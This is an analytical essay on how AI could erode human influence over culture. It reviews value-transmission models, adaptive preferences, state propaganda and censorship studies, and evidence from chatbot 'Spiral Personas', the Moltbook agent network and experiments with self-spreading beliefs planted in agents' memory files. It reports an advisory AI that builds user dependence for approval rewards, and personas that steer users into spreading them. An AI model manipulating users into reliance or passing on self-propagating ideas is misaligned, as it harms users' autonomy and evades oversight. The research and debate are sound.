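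Wealth may also affect what people want more directly than the model allows. Kanwal and Tran cite large cross-country surveys that closely link people's values to economic security and stable institutions, and Ronald Inglehart's argument that early-life conditions form a person's core values. If so, a public that stays prosperous will keep producing some of the values that go with prosperity, whatever its media promote.

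Davidson disputes the model's assumption that part of the culture favours the rival view regardless of what anyone wants. If human owners decide what that part contains, then *m* depends on who owns the media, and therefore on material power. The model shows that wealth and elections don't automatically protect a value, but it doesn't show whether AI would produce an *m* of 0.3 or who would decide that.

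Davidson also thinks that human instincts would stop the worst cultures. We can add this to the model by supposing that a fraction *b* of the children who would otherwise end up with the rival view adopt the value by instinct instead. With the starting values, the share of people who keep the value settles at *b*/(0.12 + 0.88*b*). If half of these children adopt it, as they might with a fear of death, about 89% of people keep the value. If 5% do, about 30% keep it, and if none do, it dies out. Instinct would therefore protect the wish to stay alive far better than a preference for human judges.

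But a culture can leave an instinct intact and change people's beliefs about how to satisfy it. One commenter on Kulveit's essay imagines a highly persuasive set of ideas that convinces everyone to upload themselves, replacing their bodies with software copies of their minds. Those people might want to live as much as anyone ever has, but if they are wrong to believe the copy is them, that instinct won't have protected them.

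People also disagree about how fast this could happen. Davidson notes that radical cultural change has often had to wait for an older generation to die, which may take much longer if AI extends people's lives. One commenter replies that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they leave their jobs and the places where people make culture. The commenter also compares time spent with AIs to mass immigration, because it surrounds people with a large new population that has its own habits. In the model, that would mean a higher *m*, and adults who change their minds would speed up the change further.

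### Copying people who do well

Davidson hopes that people will copy those who visibly flourish. This would be a correction from within human culture, since people whom AI exploits would lose status and economic influence.

Suppose that children who copy the surrounding culture are more likely to copy people who hold the value than people who don't. With *d* at 0.6 and *m* at 0.3, a value that has become rare survives only if its holders are at least 43% more likely to be copied. If they are twice as likely, the share of the population holding the value settles at 40%. So the correction can stop a value from disappearing and still leave its holders a minority who could be outvoted.

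It also works only where the harm is quick and easy to trace. A commenter on Kulveit's essay observes that it can miss beliefs that everyone holds at once, or that do no immediate damage, such as successionism, the view that AIs should inherit the galaxy. Another commenter mentions the toxic immortality elixirs that people in China took for centuries. Historians think that several Tang emperors died of them. The emperors were outwardly the most successful people of their time, so copying the successful would have spread the habit.

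Culture also affects what counts as doing well. If people admire a friend who has no human attachments and never seems lonely, they will copy that friend. Davidson's answer about Musk has a similar weakness. An idea that makes someone less effective may well spread less, but an idea can leave a person rich and productive while making them unhappy or harming other people. The correction he describes favours ideas that keep their holders influential, but most of us want more than that from a culture.

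### Advisers who follow preferences

Davidson's other protection is good advice. If companies can build AI systems that are truthful and do what their users want, people will be able to ask them where their choices are leading. A commenter asked why, if good advice is a protection, political leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers so often, and cited a pattern that the AI researcher Steven Byrnes calls the "conservation of wisdom".

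Byrnes doubts that an AI whose job is to satisfy people's preferences will supply wisdom they don't have. Suppose a woman has decided to upload herself and asks her assistant to find the cheapest provider. An assistant that follows her preferences will compare prices. If she also prefers not to question a belief she cherishes, it won't raise the question of whether the copy will be her. A bad outcome wouldn't prove that the assistant disobeyed her, because her preferences conflicted and it could not satisfy all of them. When a choice involves a trade-off, the assistant can also influence the decision by making one consequence more vivid than another.

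Byrnes also gives the optimistic view that people don't want terrible outcomes, and that somebody who hears one is coming will ask what to do about it. Developers could also build assistants that give more weight to the preferences a person would endorse on reflection. Byrnes would welcome that, but notes that the wisdom would then come from the developers, who decide which of a person's preferences count, and that the assistant would be changing its users on purpose. An adviser like this might save the woman from a mistake, but it would do so by shaping what she wants, and the company that built it would have a great deal of cultural influence.

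Davidson partly conceded this point. He thought advisers were more likely to fail to warn people about relative disempowerment, where the future is much worse than it could have been, than about a catastrophe that kills everyone. A slow change in what people value is the kind of loss he thought they might miss.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only talk, advising a person who can always ignore it. The more the person uses the advice, the more of their behaviour follows it. If the AI is rewarded for approval in each exchange, it does best by simply answering in short relationships and by building up the person's reliance on it in long ones. In one worked example, the switch comes between sessions of fifteen and sixteen rounds. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. The model is a simplified worst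 case, in which the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway, and never uses it to form a better plan of their own. It also keeps the person's goals fixed and leaves changes in what they want to future work. But Oberman expects people not to feel a drift in their behaviour or their goals as a loss, so they would have little reason to ask for the memory to be wiped.

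Perhaps it would be enough if a few people took good advice. If 1% did, they could invest sensibly, keep their share of the world's wealth and spend it on things they had thought about carefully. Humanity would have lost most of its influence over the future but not all of it. This works for money because a minority can spend its own money as it likes. Votes are different, as Davidson notes in his best case for the other side. If an election settles how people use some common resource, the 1% lose. A small minority also can't succeed alone where nearly everyone has to cooperate, for instance to stop companies racing to remove human oversight. So wealth gives some protection to people whose preferences culture has not captured, provided the majority doesn't vote to take it from them, and elections give them much less.

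### Social media, and bad choices as a matter of degree

Another commenter on Kulveit's essay asked whether the same argument would apply to social media. A platform can spread an idea even if its believers are neither sane nor powerful, yet the results so far, however bad, have not threatened humanity's existence. Companies and campaigns also put far more effort into persuasion than anyone did in the distant past, and most people don't ruin themselves as a result. The commenter thinks mild versions of the danger are likely, and puts the chance of an existentially bad one at perhaps 10% if people have AI advisers that act as their users intend. The commenter expects things to go wrong without such advisers, whether or not harmful ideas are the cause.

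This is a fair comparison, but social media has been widespread for only about one generation. In the transmission model, a value that starts at 80% falls to about 70% after one generation with the model's starting parameters. A survey might detect that drop, but it would not look like a catastrophe and would be hard to tell apart from ordinary changes in opinion. The commenter replies that slow harm leaves time to respond, which is true as long as the people who would have to respond still mind the harm. People also still write most social media posts, which may have limited how far social media could drift from what they want.

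The comparison is mainly relevant to whether cultural loss would be serious. Even in the commenter's mild versions, cultural loss would start while people still had money and votes.

Someone else argued that cultural disempowerment depends on AI becoming superhumanly persuasive, because otherwise people with wealth and loyal AI systems could keep AI-made culture out of their lives. Kulveit called this misleading. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, isn't superhumanly persuasive, but he helped develop ideas that have led many people to give away money and change careers. Kulveit expects advanced AIs to be at least as good at this. Kulveit seems right that redirecting people's resources doesn't take superhuman persuasion. But few would say that the people who gave their money to malaria charities were disempowered, so changing what people do with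 their wealth is not the same as taking away their influence.

The Belgian commenter objects to the word "disempowerment" for a related reason. They agree that many people will use their resources badly, by their own standards, but think this is a matter of degree. In their example, Amy falls for AI-made culture and ends up worse off than Bob, who doesn't. But the gap between Bob and Charles is 99 times as important as the gap between Amy and Bob, and the gap between Charles and Dorothy is more important still. The commenter concludes that if we are worried about wasted resources, we should help people and governments make wiser decisions in general, and not treat Amy's case as a special crisis because an AI was involved.

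The commenter is right that a waste is no worse just because an AI caused it. But Amy may differ from Bob in whether she can recover. Bob can change his mind next year and spend his money differently, while Amy can't if she has handed hers over to an AI or an uploaded copy. When people in a society make many different mistakes, some of them can point out the others'. If one culture leads most of them into the same mistake, fewer people are left to point it out, and those critics may have trouble finding an audience.

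### When a person endorses the change

Suppose Amy is happy with what she did and says so. Whether she has lost anything then depends on which preferences we take at face value. Philosophers debated this well before AI, under the name "adaptive preferences".

Elster's *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it adjusts to what a person can get, without the person choosing or noticing this. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, which he thinks is compatible with autonomy. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available.

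This suggests a test. Suppose a town's last newspaper written by people has closed, and residents say they prefer the AI-written news. If a new paper written by people opened at the same price and many residents went back to it, their stated preference would have been sour grapes. This test would give better evidence than satisfaction surveys, and if few residents went back, the result would count against Sahoo's claim of hidden loss.

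It would miss some cases, though. Elster was thinking about people with too few options, and AI mostly adds options. Someone who grew up with an endlessly patient AI companion may find human friends tiring and turn them down when they are available. Their preference wouldn't reverse, but it might still seem to us that something had gone wrong. Kanwal and Tran also report evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak, so a new paper or a new friend would start at a disadvantage.

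Martha Nussbaum asks what a person is able to do and be. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less than the men earned and did not think she was being wronged. Nussbaum accepts some adaptation, since most children who want to be great opera singers do well to adjust to their actual voices. But she objects when people adapt to lacking something that everyone should be able to have, and her list of such things includes bodily health, practical reason and close relationships with others. She cares whether people have these abilities, even if they choose not to use them. By this standard, someone who never learned how to keep a friend has been deprived, even if they are content with a machine, while a hermit who could keep a friend but prefers solitude has not.

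Nussbaum's list covers the AI companion better than Elster's test does, but somebody has to write it. Although she treats it as open to revision through discussion between cultures, if AI systems take a large part in that discussion, its outcome is no longer an independent check on them. Judging people's preferences from outside can also become an excuse for overruling them. However, Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and care, and how willing they are to speak up for themselves. Taking those wants at face value would leave the inequality in place.

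Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to meet several conditions, including that people endorse the changes on reflection and that the changes rest on good information and don't come from manipulation. Endorsement alone isn't enough, because a culture can shape that too. One way to combine the conditions is to ask whether a person would still hold a view after learning how they came to hold it.

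Two people might both vote to leave humanity's resources to AIs. One has read the arguments on both sides for years and can say what would change her mind. The other picked up the view from an AI companion that its maker had tuned to keep conversations going, and would be dismayed to find that out. It is reasonable to call only the second person disempowered, even if we think both are making a terrible mistake. Their ballots are identical, so we can't tell from the election result how many voters are in the second position. The company that made the companion holds most of the evidence that could show this, such as how the companion was trained and what it told its users.

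## How harmful cultures are held back by harming their carriers

Cultures shaped what people wanted long before AI, and some led their followers into ruin. Few of those cultures lasted, because a belief that kills or impoverishes its followers leaves fewer people to teach it to others. Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* takes its title from an example of this survival check. The prophecy behind the Xhosa cattle-killing seems to have no believers today, because it ruined the community that believed it.

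Kulveit compares this check on harmful cultures to a trade-off in epidemiology between how deadly a pathogen is and how well it spreads. COVID killed millions of people but spared most of those it infected, who then passed it on. Ebola kills so many of the people it infects, so quickly, that it spreads poorly. Similarly, the harmful ideologies that last tend to direct their harm at outsiders. The same check applies to small parts of culture, such as the many recipes for Black Forest cake, none of which is lethal to the people who make it.

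Sahoo calls the check a "weak but real guardrail", and biology suggests one reason it is weak. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes parasites that share a host. Each gains by taking more before the others do, although together they weaken the host they all depend on. In a simple model, the harm that evolves is 1 − *r*, where *r* measures how closely related the parasites are, so harm falls from its maximum when they are unrelated (*r* = 0) to zero when they are identical (*r* = 1).

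Ideas compete for people's time and money. A village church that keeps its members for life benefits when they stay well, but one of fifty apps on a phone gains little by taking less of its user's attention, since the other apps will take whatever it leaves. In a crowded media market, harming carriers could therefore do less to hold back harmful ideas, even while every idea still needs people to carry it.

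### Work and transmission

People keep a culture going by doing the work that feeds and defends the group and by passing the culture on. AI could take over either job.

A group whose beliefs make its members sick or idle has usually lost ground to more productive neighbours. If AI does the producing, such a group can stay rich and well defended while its members decline. Davidson accepts this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Here the check on harmful cultures fails because the economy has changed, so culture depends on the economy. But the check could fail while people who own capital are still rich, and Davidson relies on their spending to take its place.

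Kulveit's essay puts more weight on transmission. The trade-off between deadliness and spread breaks down when a pathogen jumps to another species. If a virus lives mainly in bats and only occasionally infects people, killing those people barely affects its spread. Similarly, harming people would barely limit an idea that passes mainly between AI systems, even if nobody had lost a job, an income or a vote. Sahoo, who expects AI to take over the transmission of culture, agrees. *Cognition spaces* (2026) notes that computers can copy ideas quickly and with few resources, and that ideas optimised for something other than human well-being may gain influence over human minds.

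Bats feed themselves, but AI systems run on computers that people pay for, which weakens the comparison. An idea that ruined or alarmed enough of those people would lose its AI carriers too. The transmission version doesn't require anyone's income to fall, but it therefore requires that the people paying for AI systems either don't notice or don't mind what the systems pass to each other. That version would be much stronger if AI systems could pay for their own computers.

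### When harm helps an idea spread

A small model shows how much the check would weaken. Let *a* be the harm an idea does to the people who carry it, and let its spread through people be

2√*a* / (1 + *a*)

The top of the fraction is how fast carriers recruit others. It rises with *a* because followers of demanding ideas give more, such as donations or evenings spent recruiting. The bottom is how fast carriers drop out, which is 1 for ordinary reasons plus *a* because of the harm. Spread is highest, at 1.0, when *a* is 1. Raising *a* from 1 to 9 makes carriers recruit three times as fast but drop out five times as fast, so spread falls to 0.6. The more harmful idea then spreads 40% less than the milder one in each round of copying. If the two ideas start out equally common, after ten rounds the harmful one has less than 1% as many carriers as the milder one.

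Now suppose that AI systems also pass both ideas to one another, which adds 10 to the spread of each, regardless of the idea's effect on people. The milder idea then scores 11.0 and the harmful one 10.6, a disadvantage of under 4%. After ten rounds, the harmful idea still has about 69% as many carriers as its rival. Selection against harm has almost disappeared, but harm still doesn't help an idea spread.

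Commenters on Kulveit's essay made much the same objection. One pointed out that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa brains to spread, yet nobody would expect the world's culture to become as bad as possible for the Xhosa. Another asked why ideas that no longer needed people would be hostile to them rather than "merely indifferent". The model supports these commenters, because harming people doesn't help an idea spread between AIs. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to chatbots, also finds it unclear whether such ideas would turn harmful. Its main reason for worry is that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. But people notice the animal viruses that kill them and overlook the harmless ones, so the pandemics are a biased sample.

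Harm becomes an advantage if it helps the idea spread. Suppose an idea persuades people to hand over money that pays for more computing, so that each unit of *a* increases its spread between AIs by 1%. The milder idea now scores 11.1 and the harmful one 11.5. Their scores would be equal at 0.5%, so once people matter little to an idea's spread, a small benefit from harming them is enough to give the harmful idea the advantage.

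Kulveit thinks ideas like these are a more likely danger than another prophecy of self-destruction, because they lead people to devote a lot of resources to spreading them through AI. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a possible example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects people may come to see keeping a "legacy human" around as an irresponsible use of resources. Anyone who acted on that belief would free up land, energy or money for AI systems.

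Wealth can even make people more of a target. In one commenter's scenario, uploaded copies of dead relatives are short of resources because living people own so much, and the ideas that spread are those that best persuade the living to hand over their property. An idea that takes a share of its followers' wages spreads best if they stay well enough to keep working, which restores some of the survival check. But an idea that gets them to hand over their savings all at once loses little if they are ruined afterwards, and the capital owners in Davidson's forecast would be exposed to this kind of loss.

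### Chatbot personas and the people who carry them

In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, based on an eleven-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit uses the story to show that AI can keep a recipe in circulation that human cooks would never settle on, though people wrote both the joke and the article.

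People did much more of the work of spreading "Spiral Personas", mystical chatbot characters that drew attention in 2025 and appeared mostly in OpenAI's GPT-4o. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes users posting "seeds", texts meant to bring out the same behaviour in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which record a persona so that it can continue elsewhere, sometimes in another company's model. Users also pasted messages from one AI to another, and one joked that they were "being used as copy and paste bots". In about 30% of cases, the persona began directing its user in a project, often one that helped it spread.

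*Persona Parasitology* argues that how much a persona can harm people depends on how it travels.

| Route | What people still do | Harm the route can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship with a chatbot | Keep coming back | Low, because a user who breaks down may stop |
| Promotion on forums and social media | Post and recruit | Higher, because the user only has to function long enough to post |
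| Text that enters training data | Upload it once | Higher still |
| Messages between AIs | Nothing | No limit from the loss of human carriers |

The essay predicted that by late 2026 the personas would split into distinct strains suited to different routes, and said it would count against strong selection if they still looked alike. A commenter on Kulveit's essay thinks the personas already benefit AI at people's expense, because some users campaigned against the retirement of GPT-4o. Those users were plausibly worse off, but the commenter offers no evidence of this. They also acted as ordinary customers asking a company to keep a product, and the company made the decision.

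### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and found many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities. Agents debated whether they were conscious and promoted a religion called Crustafarianism, whose symbols were crustaceans and moulting. AIs seemed to have begun making a culture of their own.

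It was hard to tell, however, who was writing the posts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) noted that the site did little to verify its accounts, and that public posts alone could not show how much of Crustafarianism people had prompted. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and tried to use timing to separate prompted posting from unprompted posting. The agents' software wakes them on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while human prompting makes the intervals irregular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, about 15% were regular and 55% clearly irregular. Li traced six themes that had attracted attention, including Crustafarianism and claims of consciousness, and found that none began with a clearly regular account.

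The method is indirect, and technical faults can also make an agent post irregularly. Li mainly checked it against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in. But Li says in one place that human-run agents returned first and in another that scheduled agents did, so the shutdown supports the method less well than Li suggests. The finding about origins is still a reason not to treat Crustafarianism as a religion that AIs founded by themselves.

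Some habits spread among the agents. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month. They posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile early posts led to more conflict in the replies. But these effects may not last. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) reports that earlier work found limited evidence of lasting socialisation, stable influence or shared memory on the site. Li found that nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that the character of an opening post faded by half in less than one further level of replies.

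In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) searched Moltbook for messages that agents had passed on because the messages asked them to. Among about 700,000 posts left after removing a large spam campaign, they found roughly 2,000, from about 400 accounts, that asked agents to pass them on. In nearly every case, one or a few accounts produced most of the traffic, and the message stopped spreading when they stopped posting. Crustafarianism was a partial exception, because other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down, though some of them may have picked it up from human owners who had seen it elsewhere online.

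### Planted ideas in the laboratory

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested whether ideas could spread between agents without humans passing them on. In one experiment, an agent with a planted belief exchanged messages with a new agent. The software then erased the conversation, so only what the second agent had saved in its files could influence its next one. Some beliefs survived ten conversations in a row.

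The messages often changed as agents passed them on. One about AI rights lost its claims about rights but kept a promise to treat every mind as real. Another about American dominance became a concern for the hardware and operating system the agents ran on. Agents passed on the messages as readily as before, even when little of the original belief was left. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of selection, in which ideas change to suit AI carriers. But people had started the process by choosing the beliefs and using another AI to rewrite the messages over many rounds until they spread well.

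The messages also shared a style, with talk of resonance, networks and persistence, much like the Spiral Personas. Most of these themes were about as common in newly generated messages as in those that had survived selection, so they came largely from what AI models associate with spreading ideas. If the Spiral Personas look alike for the same reason, we could learn little from their similarity about what helps them spread.

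Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models used most, passed on none of the harmful ideologies, while the other, Gemini 3 Flash, passed on several. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune. None of the more than 150 new messages then tried against agents with the warning got past the first meeting.

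These results suggest that ideas that harm people can still be selected against once AIs pass ideas among themselves. The harmful messages mostly failed because developers had trained the models to refuse them, regardless of whether the messages damaged their carriers. In the model above, if AIs pass on the harmful idea 10% less often than the milder one, its score falls to 9.6, compared with 11.0 for the milder idea. That disadvantage of about 13% is more than three times what remains of the survival check.

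But a model can only refuse harm that it recognises. Some harmful actions spread when the messages presented them as helpful. Concern for the welfare of AIs, which the study counted as harmless, spread in most of the models tested, and an argument for giving AIs more of humanity's resources might look much the same. This protection also lasts only as long as companies choose to train models to refuse harmful ideas, whereas people had the survival check without having to arrange it.

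### Hanson's case for competition among AIs

The economist Robin Hanson worries about "cultural drift", in which a society's values change without much correction because few societies now fail as a result of their values. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that capitalism could provide that correction if people let it shape the cultures of AIs. Most people resist letting markets control more of human life, but he thinks they will object less to markets controlling AIs. AIs with wasteful habits or beliefs would then presumably lose out to more productive ones.

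Hanson thinks this could fail in two ways. People might love AIs so much that they protect them from market pressure, as they protect one another. Or they might fear AIs and pass laws that bind them to human culture, which would stop better-adapted AI cultures from evolving. He hopes for an attitude between the two. The refusals that Papadopoulos and colleagues observed look like a mild case of the binding he warns against, since developers trained the models to hold to human values. In the experiments, this training helped stop harmful ideas.

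One reader of Hanson's post asked why anyone would want AI cultures to be better adapted, when the obvious adaptation would be to leave people out. Another objected that an "adaptive" culture could be one that is good at spreading itself, helping its members survive and have children, or making money for whoever owns the AI. This second reader noted that birth rates have fallen in modern capitalist societies, so a culture can succeed commercially while its members have fewer children.

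Hanson's proposal would restore a survival check, but that check would protect AIs and their profits. If AIs earned their income mainly from people who could take their money elsewhere, competition would also hold back many of the ideas that harmed those people, as Davidson expects. It would protect people much less if the AIs sold mostly to one another.

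## How states control culture, and where that control fails

If neither paying customers nor the dying-out of ruinous ideas can be relied on to keep culture good for people, a government could step in, for example by requiring labels on AI-made media, limiting AI companions for children or paying for human journalism. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may only shift the problem to the state. A state that decides which AI-made culture is acceptable gains power over how its citizens understand the world, and those citizens are supposed to keep the state in check. Giving voters more power over the state does not solve the problem either, because the state then becomes more exposed to culture's effects on voters.

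They see the same difficulty with income. Suppose AI does most of the work and the government supports people with taxes on AI profits. People would then depend on a government that no longer needed them to be productive or cooperative, and that could cut off their income. The same government might then control both their income and what they read.

Governments have tried to shape culture for a long time, so researchers have been able to measure how well it works.

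### Schools, licences, money and the firewall

States can shape culture through schools, which reach people when they are young and are usually compulsory. A state can also run broadcasters itself, or license private ones, which then risk losing their licenses. It can fund films, universities and newspapers, or buy advertising in the newspapers it likes. These tools do not always narrow what people hear. American licensing rules, for example, protect variety by stopping one company from buying most of a town's television stations.

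States use censorship to remove material that their other tools have not shaped. China censors mostly through the organisations that publish material, and much less by threatening readers. Domestic outlets censor themselves or follow orders from the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and social media companies filter keywords and delete posts. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites and at the time blocked nine of the world's twenty most visited news sites. Anyone could get round it with software that cost at most 25 dollars a month. The government slowed or cut off some of these tools at sensitive times but otherwise mostly left them alone, presumably because businesses needed them. Only about 3% of internet users regularly paid for one.

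People's dependence on the state could strengthen all of these tools. An independent newspaper needs readers whose money the government cannot withdraw, and a teacher who objects to a textbook needs somewhere else to work. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil-funded rentier states partly supports this. In those states, citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But this is evidence about obedience, and people can obey a government without believing what it says.

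### A new politics textbook

Between 2004 and 2010, China's Ministry of Education, which wanted to give students "a correct worldview", replaced high-school textbooks a few provinces at a time. Students in the same province who started high school a year apart could therefore spend three years with different politics books. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this difference to measure the new book's effect. They surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates and compared those who had studied the new book with those who had studied the old one, allowing for differences between provinces and year groups.

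The new book gave much more space to the rule of law and China's own version of democracy. The word "election" appeared 120 times, up from twice. Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more, thought bribery was less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were about 10–20% of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to between the 54th and 58th percentile.

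Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people not already holding a view who adopted it because of the message. The median across their questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of them. Earlier research had estimated a rate of roughly 3–8% for Fox News.

In the survey, 65% of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower on a five-point scale, which suggests that they felt free to be critical and were not just repeating approved answers. The book seems to have affected the views it was written to affect, since students' trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change. Its effects were still present among students who had left school several years earlier. Fewer than one in five invited students answered the online survey, but 78% took part when the researchers took a paper version to the dormitories.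 The paper version gave similar results on trust in government and on markets, though some other results differed.

The reform also failed in places. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, and if anything they cared slightly less. The researchers suggest this was because the book said little about the environment and students thought protecting it would slow economic growth, which the government also wanted. Students' sense of national identity did not change measurably, and neither did their political activity, though Beijing students had few chances to be politically active. The state could shift opinion on subjects where it had a clear message and repeated it often, but even there it did not persuade most of the students who had not already agreed.

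### Free access that hardly anyone used

The students in that survey could have read other views online with some effort. Chen and Yang tested what happens when that effort is no longer needed. In a study of about 1,800 university students in Beijing, they gave some students eighteen months of free access to software that bypasses the firewall. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on the blocked foreign news sites.

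Some of the students with free access also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small prizes. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by a Stanford research centre, reports that about 1,400 students took part in the experiment and that the encouraged students' reading of the *New York Times* in Chinese rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the prizes stopped. They learned about events that Chinese media had left out, became more pessimistic about the economy, and trusted the government about 21% less than students without exposure. They were also more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to protest. At the end, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access.

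Chen and Yang conclude that censorship works partly by leaving people with no wish to seek out censored information. The students they studied underestimated foreign news because they had hardly ever read any. They had some interest in politics and were not especially afraid. Researchers had observed something close to what Lukes meant by power that stops a grievance from forming.

These results also expose a weakness in Elster's idea that an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option becomes available. If we had watched only the students with free access, we would have concluded that they did not want foreign news. It took a few months of small prizes to find out that many of them did. An audience that seems content with AI-made news could also want something else, even if nobody opens a free alternative.

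Knowledge spread a little between students. If one student learned about a censored event from foreign news, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure to simulate the effect on the whole student population. In the simulation, free access alone left censorship intact, even when many more students had it, but access with encouragement for everyone led to an informed student body. So censorship can survive when people have ways around it, as long as few are curious enough to use them.

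### West German television

East Germany could not keep out West German television, which most of its people watched. Many Western scholars and politicians later credited these broadcasts with weakening communism. Kern and Hainmueller tested this in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), using a survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans that a state youth institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989.

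Kern and Hainmueller used where people lived to estimate the effect of watching West German television. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. The signal barely reached the district of Dresden because of its terrain and its distance from the transmitters, and 64% of respondents there never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the other districts surveyed. Few people could have moved for better reception, since East Germans moved to another county only about once every 64 years. The method works only if Dresden was otherwise typical, and it was close to average on most of the social and economic measures they checked and in the regional election of 1946.

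East Germans who could watch West German television were about 11–15% more supportive of the regime than those who could not, probably because they watched it for fun. Viewers were more satisfied with their leisure options, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because the programmes showed unemployment and crime, but that difference was less than half as large and could be due to chance. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that Kern later argued that Western broadcasts had not helped to spur the 1989 revolution.

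Culture that a state does not control can still help the state by making life more bearable. A government that wanted a quiet public might do better to leave AI entertainment alone than to censor it. If this effect is general, people could lose interest in political change without anyone trying to change their beliefs.

### What people say in public

Soviet bloc governments had every tool described so far and ran the economy as well. Most people worked for the state, and schools taught Marxism-Leninism. In the East German survey, 64% of the young respondents said they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview. Less than a year later the Berlin Wall fell, and in the free election of March 1990 the ruling party's successor won about 16% of the vote.

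To encourage honest answers, the institute had people fill in unmarked questionnaires and put them in a sealed urn, and about 35% did disagree with the statement on Marxism-Leninism. Some of the 64% who agreed may still have been hiding their views, and others may have agreed without much conviction. Kern and Hainmueller accept that they cannot rule out that people hid their views, but this would bias their result only if people in Dresden did so more or less often than people elsewhere.

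Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls hiding such views preference falsification. In his model, each person has a private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot, and a public one. Taking a side in public wins them approval from others on that side, but they suffer psychologically if they say something they do not believe. They ignore their own effect on who governs because it is tiny.

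We can turn this into numbers. Let *x* be a person's private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let *S* be the share of people who already oppose the government openly. Suppose that supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*), which is the share of people on that side plus how well it fits the person's own view. Opposing it is worth *S* + *x*. A person then speaks out once

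*S* ≥ 1 − *x*

Someone with an *x* of 0.8 will wait until 20% of people oppose the government openly. That figure is the person's threshold.

Suppose ten people's private opposition to the government, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Seven of them would vote against the government in a secret ballot. Only the first opposes it publicly, because the next two won't join until 20% of the group does, and so far only 10% has. Then the price of bread rises, and one of those two moves from 0.8 to 0.9.

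| Step | Thresholds reached | People openly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price rise | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 3 |
| 3 | 25% and 30% | 5 |
| 4 | 40% and 45% | 7 |
| 5 | 60% and 70% | 9 |

Open opposition has grown from one person to nine, although only one person's private view has changed, and only slightly. A secret ballot would have gone seven to three against the government on both days. Two of the nine now hide their preference for the old government, so public opinion still doesn't quite match private opinion.

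Kuran uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. The same reasoning fits Eastern Europe in 1989, where people had helped make governments they despised look invincible.

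The example also shows how dependence on the state could suppress dissent. Suppose the government pays everyone's income, and the fear of losing it adds 0.1 to the value of supporting the government. This raises every threshold by five percentage points. Even the opponent most willing to speak now waits until 5% of people have spoken, so nobody speaks and the price rise changes nothing, though seven people still oppose the government in private.

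A government could get the same silence by persuasion. If schools lowered everyone's private preference by 0.05, each threshold would again rise by five points. This is one reason not to dismiss effects as small as those of the Chinese textbook. The effects of persuasion would also last longer than those of payments. If the payments stopped, the old thresholds would return at once and the next price rise could start a revolt. The two societies look the same from outside, which makes cultural loss hard to measure.

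In the Soviet bloc, some of the people who kept silent privately disagreed with the state and others had accepted what it taught, but nobody knows the proportions. Some of the teaching lasted, and East Germans' views on what the state should provide changed only slowly after 1990. Support for the governments disappeared quickly.

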